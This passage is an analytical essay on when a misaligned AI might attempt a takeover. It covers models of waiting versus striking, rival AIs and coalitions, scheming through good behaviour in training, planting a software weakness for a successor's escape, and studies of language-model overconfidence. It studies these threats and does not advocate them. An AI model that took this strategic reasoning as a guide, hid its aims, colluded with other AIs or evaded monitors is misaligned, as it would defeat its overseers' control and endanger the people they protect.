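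Carlsmith examines the same problem with three models that were hypothetical in 2023. GPT-6 cannot escape human control, but GPT-8, two years later, will be able to. Keeping its aims intact through its own training helps GPT-6 achieve them only if GPT-8 shares them. GPT-6 might influence the training of GPT-7, and GPT-7 might do the same for GPT-8, but both would still be monitored. The models might also have similar aims anyway, because their designs and training data are similar, and GPT-6 would then lose little by leaving the takeover to GPT-8. An AI therefore has a stronger reason to act before its successors arrive when it has less in common with them.

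Training can also change the aims of an AI that stays in use. Suppose an AI's chance of success is 10% now and doubles every year, to 80% in three years. If there is a 30% risk each year that training will replace its aims with unrelated ones, it has a 34% chance of keeping them for three years. Its chance of succeeding with its original aims is then 34% of 80%, or 27%, so waiting is better than acting now at 10%. If the yearly risk is 60%, that chance falls to 5%, and acting immediately is better. The break-even point is a yearly risk of 50%, which cancels the doubling. A partial change of aims would matter less, since success would still achieve some of the AI's original aims.

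Discovery works the same way. An AI with a 20% yearly risk of replacement, a 20% risk of retraining and a 20% risk of discovery, all independent, has a 51% chance of getting through a year without any of these happening. Its chance of success has to almost double every year to make waiting worthwhile. Better monitoring can make an early attempt less likely to succeed, but it can also give a misaligned AI less reason to wait, especially if the AI knows that an inspection is coming.

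An AI might try to protect its aims by behaving well during training so that its developers see nothing to correct. Carlsmith calls this scheming when the AI does it to gain power later. He gives about a 25% chance that a goal-directed model somewhat better than humans, trained by the standard methods of 2023, would be doing this to a substantial extent. One of his main doubts is whether the strategy would work, because training keeps adjusting the model even while it behaves well, and those adjustments may change its aims. The AI can be patient if good behaviour preserves its aims, but otherwise it gains less by waiting and may make an early attempt, or pursue its aims openly and let training correct it.

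Some current models do reason about how training will affect later behaviour. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that this language model occasionally considered, for example, that a bad action now might be reinforced and make similar actions more likely later. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, found this reasoning in transcripts of routine tests. The researchers had not tried to elicit it, and the test environments did not mention training or future models. Their best guess is that it grew out of the model's habit of reasoning about how to get a high score.

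An AI would need this kind of reasoning to work out how long its aims will last. But the finding is very weak evidence about takeover. GLM-5.3 seemed to protect goals that it thought its developers wanted, and Højmark and Newman do not describe it weighing trying to seize power against waiting. They worry that a misaligned model could use the same reasoning to preserve its own goals by behaving well, which would be a patient strategy.

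### When rivals multiply

Rival AIs are another reason not to wait, and titotal's essay offers a simple model of the trade-off. An AI has to defeat humanity first, which it does with probability *P*(*t*) if it attacks at time *t*. It then has to defeat all the other AIs that exist by that time. If there are *N*(*t*) AIs in total and each is equally likely to win that final contest, the AI's overall chance is

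*P*(*t*) / *N*(*t*)

Both numbers grow exponentially, though *P* stops at 100%. *N* can also be an adjusted count, which grows more slowly if early AIs have an advantage over later ones and faster if later ones are stronger.

The table shows two cases, both with invented growth rates. In each, the AI starts with a 1% chance of beating humanity and no rivals. In the first three columns of figures, that chance doubles every year and the number of AIs grows by half. In the last three, the chance grows by half every year and the number of AIs doubles.

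| Year | Chance against humanity | Number of AIs | Overall chance | Chance against humanity | Number of AIs | Overall chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1% | 1 | 1% | 1% | 1 | 1% |
| 2 | 4% | 2.3 | 1.8% | 2.3% | 4 | 0.6% |
| 4 | 16% | 5.1 | 3.2% | 5.1% | 16 | 0.3% |
| 6 | 64% | 11.4 | 5.6% | 11.4% | 64 | 0.2% |
| 8 | 100% | 25.6 | 3.9% | 25.6% | 256 | 0.1% |

When the AI's power grows faster than the number of rivals, its best time to attack is after about 6.6 years. By then it is certain to defeat humanity, and its overall chance of success peaks at 6.8%. Further delay only adds rivals. The AI would still prefer a faster plan with worse odds against humanity. A plan with a 50% chance of defeating humanity after three years would give it an overall chance of about 15%, because it would face far fewer rivals.

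When the rivals multiply faster, the overall chance falls by a quarter every year, and the AI's best choice is to attack at once with a 1% chance. An AI with any other starting chance, even 0.001%, would also do best to attack immediately, because waiting would only shrink its overall chance. titotal calls this the kamikaze scenario and expects it to produce a stream of doomed attacks by weak AIs that know they are weak.

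That is almost the opposite of McCluskey's first mover, which thinks it is strong. But an observer could easily confuse the two, because in both cases a weak AI attacks early and fails.

titotal thinks that takeover is very hard and that early AGIs will be quite dumb, and so expects rivals to multiply faster than any AI's chance of success grows. This depends partly on what an AGI costs to build. If each one needs a huge facility, rivals will appear slowly. Even an AI that is well ahead may feel some of this pressure, because, as Carlsmith points out, AIs at other companies will be improving quickly too. He also imagines a model at a second-tier company that foresees a general AI uprising in a few years. It could wait and join in, but by then so many stronger AIs might be competing for power that it would get nothing.

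The model's weakest part is its assumption that every outcome except total victory is worth zero to the AI, which leaves the AI with nothing to lose. If peaceful cooperation gave the AI even 2% of the value of victory, a 1% chance of victory would no longer be worth taking, and the AI in the last three columns would never attack. The kamikaze scenario therefore requires AIs with very demanding aims as well as fast-growing competition. titotal takes the assumption about aims from other people's arguments about AI risk and doesn't necessarily share it.

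Competition could also lead to a failure that was never a serious bid for power. titotal suggests that an AI might arrange for a rival to carry out a limited attack, killing perhaps hundreds or thousands of people, so that frightened governments would slow the development of new AIs. In titotal's example, an AI that does this in the third year raises its eventual chance of victory from 1% to 2%. By the sixth year, there are too many rivals for the plan to help.

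### What raises the threshold

A takeover is worth less if it ruins what the AI wanted. Carlsmith gives the example of someone who would gladly accept a peaceful, flourishing kingdom as a gift but could conquer it only with nuclear weapons, which would leave a wasteland. An AI that needed working factories and power stations would likewise lose much of what it wanted in a destructive war. An AI's inhibitions also matter more when takeover is hard. If it has a thousand ways to win, it can probably find one that doesn't involve, say, lying to people, but if it has only one or two, it may not.

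Fear of failure can greatly raise the chance of success an AI would need before acting. If success is worth 100 and waiting is worth 20, the AI needs a 20% chance when failure is worth 0, but a 60% chance when failure is worth −100. Failure might be this bad for an AI if people responded by retraining it towards aims it strongly opposed. An AI that expected to be retrained anyway would have less to lose by failing.

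An AI with modest aims might also get most of what it wants by trading or asking for it. It could earn money, exchange its work for computing power, or make open requests. People have conflicting aims too, and very few try to conquer the world. Carlsmith notes that many people would benefit from a billion dollars but do not try to start billion-dollar companies, though many of them would cross the street to pick up a cheque for that amount. The comparison with people is therefore reassuring only while takeover is difficult.

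Overconfidence makes compromise harder. Suppose control of the world is worth 100 units to an AI and a fight would do it 10 units of harm, whether it wins or loses. If it correctly puts its chance of winning at 20%, a fight is worth 10 units to it, and it should accept any reliable offer worth more than that. If it thinks its chance is 70%, it will hold out for more than 60. People might reasonably refuse such a demand from an AI that weak, which could lead to a fight that both sides would have avoided if the AI had judged its chances correctly.

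Developers could try to raise the threshold by rewarding cooperation. In the case where waiting is worth 20, a promised reward worth 30 would raise the threshold from 20% to 50%. If the AI thought there was a one in three chance that people would keep the promise, the threshold would rise only to 30%. The reward must also depend on continued cooperation, because a gift that the AI keeps whatever it does adds the same amount to *S*, *F* and *W* and leaves the threshold unchanged.

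Rewards that people can deliver soon are more credible than promises about the distant future. They also suit an AI that cares about the near term, because a takeover might take too long to give it what it wants. But if an AI wants control of everything, people may not be willing to offer a large enough reward.

An AI with a high threshold can still be dangerous. One AI may wait because it is content, and another because it expects an 80% chance of success next year. The rule gives both the same threshold today, but the second is much more dangerous.

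### Could AIs restrain the rashest among them?

AIs that planned to take over eventually would have a common interest in stopping any AI from trying too soon. titotal describes a coalition whose members share knowledge until victory is almost certain and destroy any AI that refuses to join. This may be the worst outcome for people, because the members could also correct one another's mistakes.

But the members would also be planning to destroy one another. titotal illustrates this with two AIs that can each strike first or wait. The table gives one AI's percentage chance of final victory.

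| | The other AI waits | The other AI strikes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| This AI waits | 50 | 10 |
| This AI strikes | 51 | 20 |

Each AI does better by striking, whatever the other does. So both strike and get 20, though both would have got 50 if neither had struck. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off.

The result depends on a successful surprise attack being worth slightly more (51) than mutual patience (50). If the attack were worth 49, two AIs would both wait if each were more than 10/11, or about 91%, sure that the other would. Suppose an AI faced ten others under these same payoffs, each with a 99% chance of waiting. The chance that all ten would wait is just over 90%, which is below the 10/11 threshold, so the AI should strike.

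Reliable commitments could solve the problem. An AI that wants red paperclips and one that wants blue ones might agree to make both, in proportion to their strength, instead of fighting. Carlsmith discusses a proposal by Yudkowsky in which one AI builds a promise to share power into its own code and another AI checks it. If the AIs were neural networks like today's, the first would need to be able to rewrite itself in this way, and the second to read the result. They would probably also have to keep the interpretability methods that made this possible hidden from humans. Carlsmith considers these strong assumptions for AIs that are only somewhat more capable than people.

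Agreements between generations of AI are harder still. GPT-6 might hide a weakness in some software so that GPT-8 could use it to escape, and expect a share of power in return. But once GPT-8 had escaped, GPT-6 could not force it to share power. Yudkowsky suggests that a sufficiently advanced GPT-8 would share it anyway, because GPT-6 would have helped only if it had correctly predicted that GPT-8 would do so. Carlsmith takes the possibility seriously but calls such schemes speculative. He is more worried about AIs that already have similar aims, because they would need no agreement. He expects GPT-6's values to be much closer to those of GPT-8, or of a rival company's model trained in a similar way, than to those of any given human. Such AIs would have less reason to race one another, and so less reason to act at low odds.

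AIs with conflicting aims might restrain a rash AI by reporting it. According to titotal, an AI that wants people to trust it has a strong incentive to expose its competitors, because doing so removes rivals and improves its reputation. If one AI came close to winning, all the others would have reason to help humanity stop it. But people could not safely rely on this help. Carlsmith describes a case in which one company's AI goes rogue, people ask another company's AI to help stop it, and the second AI then goes rogue too, without an agreement between them.

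An AI that can neither restrain a rash rival nor safely report it may decide to act first. Suppose an AI would have an 80% chance of success if it waited and no rival tried first. It would then act now only if its current chance were at least 80%. If there is an even chance that a rival will try first, with a 20% chance of success, and this AI gets nothing if the rival succeeds, its threshold for acting now falls to 72%. If the rival's failure would also lead people to improve their defences enough to halve this AI's chance, the threshold falls to 56%. In this example, the expected response to a failed attempt lowers the threshold by 16 percentage points, twice as much as the risk that the rival wins.

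Once one AI lowers its threshold for acting, the others have more reason to expect an early attempt, so they lower theirs too. This can happen even if every AI is perfectly calibrated about its own chances. Each only has to believe that one of the others is overconfident, and that belief becomes more reasonable as the number of AIs grows.

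## Whether AI systems overestimate what they can do

An AI that overrates itself may attempt a takeover too early even if it has no rivals. Nobody can measure how AIs would judge their chances of success, but researchers can ask a model how likely it is to complete an ordinary task, let it try, and compare its estimate with the result. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, by Casey Barkan, Sid Black and Oliver Sourbut, describes three such experiments on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The newest models tested were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

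### Three experiments with software tasks

In the first experiment, the models read 1,140 short programming problems and estimated their probability of solving each one in a single attempt. The prompt warned that failing after predicting success would be a very serious mistake. The models attempted the problems separately. The researchers switched off hidden reasoning, because a model that could think first might solve the problem before giving its estimate.

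Every model overestimated its success rate. Among the Claude models, the overestimate shrank steadily as general ability rose, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

The researchers also measured discrimination, the ability to tell tasks one can do from tasks one cannot. The usual score, AUROC, is the probability that a model gave a higher estimate to a randomly chosen task it solved than to a randomly chosen task it failed. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Most models did better than guessing. Several GPT and Llama models scored higher than most of the Claude models, though discrimination tended to improve with ability only among the Claude models.

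The second experiment made failure costly. Each model received nine contracts in a row, each offering payment for solving one programming problem. A model that accepted earned $1 for a correct solution and lost $1 for a wrong one, and it saw the result before the next offer. The researchers drew on 271 problems that all the models had solved and 193 that all had failed, with small changes for two models released later. They used all 512 possible sequences of nine solvable and unsolvable problems. A model would break even on average by accepting every contract or by declining every one. With perfect foresight, it would earn an average of $4.50 per sequence.

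The models had instructions to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates or its decisions, and its profit stayed near zero. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted only about half of the contracts, and its profit rose. But its stated estimates fell much less than its acceptance rate, and it got no better at telling solvable problems from unsolvable ones. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the end, while Claude Opus 4, a larger model, did worse than all the Sonnets. At the ninth contract, every model's average estimate of its chance of success was still above 50%.

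The third experiment used 499 software repair tasks that each took many steps. A model could run up to 70 commands, and after each one it estimated its chance of success. All ten models were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten, became much less overconfident. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were no better than the others at predicting their success.

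Progress on a task therefore did not reliably help the models predict whether they would succeed. In the early steps, the Sonnet models became better at telling successes from failures because their confidence rose quickly on the tasks they would solve. Later their confidence also rose on the tasks they would fail, and their ability to tell the two apart fell below its starting level. Several of them improved again when the researchers asked them to reflect on their submitted work.

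### Judging the odds and ranking the options

Overconfidence would affect a first takeover attempt differently from poor discrimination, meaning difficulty telling which attempts would succeed. Suppose an AI has ten opportunities to seize control, only one of which would succeed, and it acts only when it estimates at least a 50% chance of success.

Suppose an AI has ten opportunities to attempt a takeover, and only one would succeed. If it gives each a 10% chance, it is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell which one that is, and it never acts because 10% is too low. If it gives the good opportunity 95% and the others 60% each, it can identify the good one but is badly overconfident. It will choose correctly if it sees all ten at once. But if they arrive one at a time in random order, it will act on the first, which has a 90% chance of failing.

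Good discrimination therefore helps an AI most when choosing between plans, while calibration matters more when deciding whether to act now or wait. Barkan and colleagues found that most models have some discrimination but make estimates that are too high, a combination that leads to early attempts. But an overconfident AI with good discrimination would be more dangerous than its average error suggests, because it might still choose its best plan.

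### Caution as a counterweight

The contracts also showed how the models turned their estimates into decisions. Someone who cared only about average profit would accept any contract with more than a 50% chance of success. Barkan and colleagues found that each model applied a threshold fairly consistently, though the threshold could depend on how much money the model had made so far. The decisions were roughly rational given the models' estimates, which were too high.

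The researchers used these thresholds to work out how much each model valued gains and losses. Suppose a model that has not yet made any money accepts only contracts where it gives itself more than a 70% chance of success. At exactly 70% it is indifferent, so a 70% chance of gaining a dollar must balance a 30% chance of losing one. Losing a dollar therefore counts 70/30, or about 2.3, times as much as gaining one. All the models were risk-averse in this sense. Most were less so once they had lost more than two dollars, much as people sometimes gamble more when they are behind.

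Sonnet 3.5 could remain overconfident and still make money because it was risk averse. When its estimates dropped slightly, many contracts fell below its threshold for accepting them, so it declined them.

The same could happen with a takeover attempt. Suppose an AI overestimates its log-odds of success by 1. If it acted once it estimated a 50% chance of success, its true chance would be 27%. If risk aversion raised that threshold to 73%, its true chance would be 50%. Both attempts would be premature by the AI's own standard, and by the same amount in log-odds, but the more cautious AI would succeed about twice as often. Caution therefore makes an attempt come later and a failed first attempt less likely, which is good for people only if they use the extra time.

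It is unclear how far this caution would carry over to other settings, because the instructions told the models to decline contracts they were unsure about and the stakes were a few imaginary dollars.

### What has changed since 2025

Later studies of agents found similar overconfidence. Kaddour and colleagues, whose agents greatly overrated finished code changes, also collected estimates at other stages. Before starting work, Gemini 3 Pro estimated its chance of success at 99% on average, but it solved only 22% of the tasks. Estimates made partway through were lower. Three-quarters of the way through, Claude Opus 4.5's estimates averaged 17%, below its true success rate of 27%. This drop in confidence did not help predict failure, because it was slightly larger on the attempts that succeeded than on those that failed.

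Seeing the finished code did not help the models predict success either. All three were slightly better at telling successes from failures before the work began than afterwards, with discrimination scores of 0.62 against 0.58 for GPT-5.2-Codex and 0.64 against 0.55 for Claude. With only 100 tasks, these differences could be due to chance. In one case, an agent that had only read the problem gave a 45% chance of success and correctly named the main risk. Another agent, which saw the plausible-looking solution, gave 82%, but the solution failed.

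Weaker models may overestimate their abilities more. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, asked three models to predict their success on tasks that involve typing commands into a computer. GLM-5.2, a leading open model, overestimated its success by 13 points on one set of tasks and 15 on a harder one. The overestimates were 22 and 24 points for Tmax-9B, a small model trained for such work, and 38 and 41 points for Qwen3.5-9B, the model Tmax-9B was built from. On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of its 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none of its 32.

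This fits titotal's assumption that AIs that are worse at forecasting will also be worse at taking over. But the evidence covers only three models, two of them closely related, and Barkan and colleagues found no such trend among GPT and Llama models. On the harder set, all three models' predictions also fell by less than their success rates did, which suggests that an AI may overestimate its chances at something harder than anything it has tried.

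The closest test to an unrehearsed task comes from mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling. It gave a probability for each and then tried them all, with web search, computation and several copies working in parallel. The researchers excluded 13 problems, mostly because they had already been solved or were badly stated. The model's estimates implied that it would solve about 54 of the remaining 87, but it solved nine.

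| Model's estimate | Problems | Average estimate | Solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50–59% | 42 | 53% | 5% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62% | 5% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72% | 18% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 83% | 38% |
| 90% or more | 1 | 90% | 0% |

The model's forecasts were worse, by a standard measure of squared error, than if it had answered 50% every time. They did partly separate the problems it solved from those it didn't, with a discrimination score of 0.71. It solved four of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or higher, and five of the other 70. Solving nine open conjectures is remarkable, so a model can be highly capable and badly overconfident at the same task. According to Khaitan and colleagues, the model repeatedly treated a plausible way of simplifying a problem as a full proof.

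An optimizer's curse probably explains part of the gap. The model chose the problems itself and kept only those it rated above 50%, so the list would contain many that it had overrated by chance. The study therefore does not measure how overconfident the model is about conjectures in general. But a takeover attempt would involve the same kind of selection, because an AI would act only on a plan it had picked because it looked likely to succeed.

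On other tasks, recent models are much better calibrated. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) found that most models tested in June were overconfident, by up to 29 points, but the leading models tested in July were close to calibrated. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested question-answering agents. GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated, though mildly overconfident when the relevant evidence was buried. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that two GPT-6 models were clearly overconfident when checking text for false or unsupported statements.

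| Model | Task | Confidence minus success rate, in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | Spotting AI-generated portraits | −6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Spotting AI-generated portraits | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Answering questions as an agent | +16 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | Settling open conjectures | +51 |
| GLM-5.2 | Command-line tasks | +13 to +15 |
| GPT-6 Sol | Checking text for false statements | +16 |
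| GPT-6 Luna | Checking text for false statements | +18 |

The three GPT-5.6 results range from almost no error to 51 points, so describing a model as overconfident means little without naming the task. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* similarly found that, among the specialised judging models it compared, the choice of dataset accounted for 58% of the variation in overconfidence and the choice of model for only 15%.

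AI systems can also overestimate how long they need. *AgentTime* (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 how long they would take to finish programming tasks, and both tended to overestimate. Giving them more information did not reliably help, and it made Sol's forecasts even longer. An AI with this tendency would tend to wait too long before attempting a takeover, unlike the first attackers in titotal's simulations. But predicting how long an agent will run before it stops is different from predicting how many years of preparation a takeover requires.

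### Confidence that a model does not state

The confidence a model states when asked may not be what guides its behaviour. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on guessing an author's age. For five of them, stated confidence either did not predict whether an answer was right or tended to be higher when the answer was wrong. Some models were more confident than others on every question.

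A model's behaviour can reveal more about its confidence than its stated estimates do. In *Search2Skill* (2026), four Qwen3 models could answer a science question directly or search for help. They searched 27 to 36 percentage points more often on questions they went on to get wrong, so they were distinguishing hard questions from easy ones before they answered. The contract decisions closely followed the stated estimates, which suggests that stated confidence and the confidence shown in behaviour agree in some settings.

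*AwarenessBench* (2026) asks a model a question and then, in a separate turn, whether it could have answered correctly. It counts the self-assessment as accurate if the model says yes and was right, or says no and was wrong. A model that is right 90% of the time could score 90% by always saying yes, even if it could not tell its right answers from its wrong ones. A high score on such a test would therefore be weak evidence that an AI could recognise the rare task it would fail.

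Researchers can also estimate a language model's confidence from the probabilities it gives to each possible next word. Their entropy is low when one word gets most of the probability. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) compared entropy with stated confidence in Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that carried out household, adventure-game and shopping tasks in text. Before any special training, low entropy predicted success better than stated confidence did in all three settings.

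Training the model to state better estimates reversed this. Its statements became the better guide, with a discrimination score of 0.85 on the shopping tasks, while the score for entropy fell to 0.43, worse than guessing. The model had become most certain of its words on the steps of attempts that would fail. A monitor that inferred confidence from entropy would have to be checked again after each round of training. Otherwise, it might rate an AI that was about to fail as likely to succeed.

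The gains in Hathidara's scores are somewhat less impressive than they look, because a simple formula using only the step number and output length scored 0.80 on the shopping tasks. After Hathidara removed the influence of both, the trained model's confidence still scored 0.81 on those tasks, but only 0.63 and 0.68 in the other two settings.

### Does training weed out overconfidence?

The commenter on McCluskey's post who doubted the selection effect expected training to weed out badly calibrated AIs. The improvement among Claude models in the first experiment and among the portrait-spotting models in July fits that expectation, but the lack of any trend among the GPT and Llama models does not.

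Whether an AI overestimates its abilities depends largely on what its training rewards. An AI that is rewarded for solving a problem and not penalised for failing loses nothing by expecting to succeed. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* cites work by Xie and colleagues (2026), who found that models trained to imitate examples tend towards calibrated confidence, while methods that optimise a reward make them overconfident. One proposed explanation is that rewarding a successful attempt reinforces every step in it, including the mistakes, so the model learns that whatever it does is right.

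Developers can reward accurate self-assessment instead. Hathidara's method gives the model a reward of 1 − (*c* − *Y*)² for each step, where *c* is its stated confidence and *Y* is 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails. The average reward is highest when the stated confidence matches the true chance of success. If the true chance is 30%, a model that says 30% receives 0.79 on average, while one that says 80% receives 0.54. In the household tasks, this training reduced the average gap between confidence and success from 0.42 to below 0.12 without making the model worse at the tasks.

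The training involved up to 2,880 attempts at tasks of one kind, so it does not show that the model would judge itself well at anything else. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that it might. The researchers trained models to decide whether to solve a problem or seek help, and the skill carried over to the unfamiliar settings they tested. Reinforcement learning worked best, although Xie and colleagues blame it for overconfidence. The two findings are compatible because Xie and colleagues' finding concerns rewards for solving problems, whereas Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues rewarded models for correctly judging which problems they could solve.

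Developers have a commercial reason to want this skill. A cheap model that recognises its limits can pass hard questions to a more expensive one, a use that Yang and colleagues demonstrate. So the commenter may well be right that average overconfidence on ordinary work will fall. But it won't fall automatically as models become more capable, and developers can only correct the errors their tests expose.

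### Would a dangerous AI correct itself?

People who write about AI risk disagree about whether an AI capable enough to threaten the world would still be overconfident. Sceptics argue that after a few bad experiences such an AI would notice that it was generally overconfident, and could easily correct this by lowering all its estimates. They also think a generally overconfident AI would waste so much effort on dead ends that it would struggle to do advanced research.

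Their opponents reply that an agent can be very capable without learning well from its mistakes, and that the most successful people are often not the best calibrated. To correct itself, an AI would have to collect real outcomes, compare them with its predictions and find the pattern in its errors. It might not do this where outcomes are hard to obtain, and it might never have done it for a subject that suddenly becomes important. One of them guesses there is about a 30% chance that the first dangerous AIs will learn from mistakes much less efficiently than people do.

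The contract experiment is the most direct test of whether a few bad experiences are enough to correct overconfidence. The models saw their results and had instructions explaining what failure meant, but all of them remained overconfident. This is partly excusable because eight results are not many. If a model accepted eight contracts and succeeded on four, that record would be about six times as likely with a true success rate of 50% as with one of 80%. The model should then become much less confident, but if it had strong reasons to believe the higher figure, it could reasonably settle on an estimate between the two. The small number of results does not excuse GPT-4.1, which hardly changed its estimates. The Sonnet models are closer to what the sceptics describe, because they changed their behaviour even though their estimates stayed too high.

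These models also could not learn permanently. They could see only the record of previous contracts, and would start the next sequence with no memory of it. One sceptic argues that future AIs will keep learning from experience, which would make general overconfidence much less likely to last. However, the Sonnet models in the third experiment became more overconfident even though they could follow their own work over dozens of steps.

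There is better evidence that overconfidence is easy to correct. Kaddour and colleagues adjusted GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates with a simple curve fitted to past results. This reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01, a far larger improvement than they got by asking the model to look for bugs. But such a curve lowers the estimates without changing their order, so it doesn't improve discrimination. After this correction, an AI that succeeds 35% of the time and can barely tell its successes from its failures would give nearly every task about a 35% chance of success. If it needed an estimate of 50% to act, it would make almost no attempts, premature or otherwise.

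The correction also requires past results from similar tasks. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra could now learn from its record that a conjecture it rates at 60% has about a 5% chance of being solved. It had no such record when it made its forecasts, and an AI considering a takeover would also lack one. The AI might use a correction from other difficult and unfamiliar tasks, but it would have to guess which ones were similar enough. The discount would be about 15 percentage points if based on command-line tasks and about 50 if based on the conjectures.

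The two sides disagree less than they first appear to. The sceptics argue against general overconfidence, but at least one of them accepts that a capable AI could make poor predictions where it has little data. This is enough for McCluskey's argument, which concerns such a case. Another participant thinks that AIs able to take over would probably manage their overconfidence, but that weaker AIs might come before them. An AI that attempted a takeover too early would be one of these weaker AIs.

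### From software to a takeover

Even the conjectures differ from a takeover in important ways. Nobody was trying to stop the model from proving them, a failed proof had no consequences for it, and it could try 87 times. People would resist a takeover and change their defences in response to what the AI did, so its chance of success would depend on decisions they had not yet made.

An AI could rehearse parts of a plan, and it might learn from ordinary work how often it can find a weakness in software or persuade a stranger to do something. But small errors in its estimates for each step can produce a large error in its estimate for the whole plan. Suppose a plan has ten independent steps, all of which must succeed, and the AI gives each a 95% chance when the true figure is 90%. It would put the plan's chance of success at about 60%, when the true figure is about 35%. An AI whose estimates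 for single steps were only five points too high would count as well calibrated on most tests.

The steps of a real plan would not be independent, and the AI might have alternatives when one failed, so the error could also be smaller than this. The AI might even underestimate its ability at deception and sabotage, because developers train models to refuse harmful tasks and it might have had little practice at either. The experiments with coding and mathematics cannot settle this, because they measure models' errors about work that developers want them to do.

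Barkan and colleagues propose a closer test, in which models would predict their success at writing code whose harmful behaviour a monitor misses. Researchers already use such tasks to check safeguards, and could repeat them often enough to compare predictions with results. A takeover, by contrast, would happen at most a few times. If an AI gave itself an 80% chance and failed, no one could tell from that one result whether it had been overconfident or unlucky.

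## Whether the first attempt would fail

Many people who cite the selection effect expect failed takeover attempts to come before a successful one. They are right if and only if the first attempt fails. So if some AI ever tries, the chance that a failure comes first is one minus the first attempt's true chance of success. Whether the AI was overconfident matters only because it affects that chance.

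In the earlier example of 100 AIs with independent errors, the first attempt fails about three times in four if the AIs wait until one estimates an 80% chance of success, but about one time in nine if they wait for an estimate of 99%. Someone unsure how strong the first AI to try would be can average over the possibilities. If a 5% chance of success and an 85% chance seem equally likely, the average is 45%, so the first attempt has a 55% chance of failing.

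### More than one failure

A series of failures also requires that other AIs remain able and willing to act after the first failure, and that their odds of success stay low. If each attempt independently has a 25% chance of success, the chance of three failures in a row is 0.75³, or about 42%. The average number of failures before the first success is three, but the most likely number is zero, with a chance of 25%, compared with 19% for exactly one and 14% for exactly two.

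Real attempts would not be independent, partly because they would all face much the same human defences. Suppose the defences are equally likely to be weak, which gives every attempt a 45% chance of success, or strong, which gives every attempt a 5% chance. The first attempt still has a 25% chance of success. But if it fails, the defences are probably strong, so the second attempt's chance is only about 20%. The chance of three failures in a row rises to 51%.

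The chance of success might also rise from one attempt to the next. In the example of 100 AIs that wait for 80%, the AI with the largest error acts first, when its true chance of success is about 25%. If the AIs' abilities keep rising and nobody learns from the failures, the AI with the second-largest error acts when its true chance is about 32%, and the third acts at about 36%. The chance that all three fail is then about 33%.

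Several AIs could also act at once. If a thousand copies of one model all tried on the same day, they would be making one attempt, and people would see one failure or none.

### Reasons to expect an early failure

In the debate over whether a dangerous AI would correct its own overconfidence, one participant expects the first misaligned AIs to misjudge their odds and fail partway through a takeover attempt. This participant argues that overconfidence makes an AI less capable because it commits to plans that turn out badly for it. On this view, traditional takeover stories contain too few warning shots.

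Uneven abilities could have a similar effect. *Preparing for a warning shot* points out that AI systems can be extremely good at some things and very weak at others, so an AI might overestimate itself in unfamiliar situations or misunderstand an important constraint. As an invented example, suppose a plan has five independent steps, and the AI has a 95% chance of succeeding at each of the four it has practised but only a 20% chance at the fifth. If it assumes the fifth is like the others, it will estimate the plan's chance of success at 77%, when the true figure is 16%.

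A reader who commented on David Manheim's essay *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* suspects, as titotal does, that AIs that misjudge their odds also tend to be less capable, which would make the first attempts more likely to fail.

The link between weakness and overconfidence lowers the first mover's odds only if poor judgement handicaps the AI in ways it doesn't notice. For instance, an AI that underestimates people's suspicion before it acts will probably keep underestimating it during the attempt. If the unnoticed handicap lowers the log-odds of success by 0.5, the first mover's chance falls from 25% to about 17%. An AI that takes its own weakness into account waits longer, which is why the link raised the first mover's odds in one of the earlier examples. Tests of current models give only mixed evidence that weaker AIs are more overconfident.

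### AIs that know when to wait

An AI with good enough judgement would not make a premature attempt. In an online debate about warning shots, one participant distinguished three abilities: taking over the world, deceiving people, and knowing whether one can take over yet. If AIs become good at deceiving people and judging their own chances before they become good at taking over, they will hide their aims until they are likely to win, and the first attempt will probably succeed. This could happen even if all three abilities grow smoothly. The participant compared it to a mutiny in which the sailors keep quiet until they are strong enough to win, so the captain may never see a failed mutiny first.

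The opening post of *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios* reaches a similar conclusion. It argues that there is only a very narrow range between an AI too stupid to do frightening damage and one too smart to fail at a takeover, and that an AI within that range would probably realise this and wait.

How long AIs would spend in that range depends on the pace of progress. Suppose the range runs from a 5% chance of success to an 80% chance, a rise of 4.3 in log-odds. If AI gains 1 in log-odds a year, crossing the range takes more than four years, and many AIs will have time to misjudge their position. If it gains 1 a month, crossing takes a little over four months. The claim that an AI in the range would know its position is harder to accept, because current models were often poor at this kind of self-assessment in the experiments with coding and mathematics.

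One safety researcher doubts that AIs would hide their aims for long enough to take over. Companies release models in a long sequence, each somewhat more capable and freer to act than the last. Any tendency to pursue hidden aims should also grow gradually and become visible well before a model could kill everyone. The researcher would find it strange for one model to develop such a tendency, care only about taking over the world, and wait for a much later model to do it.

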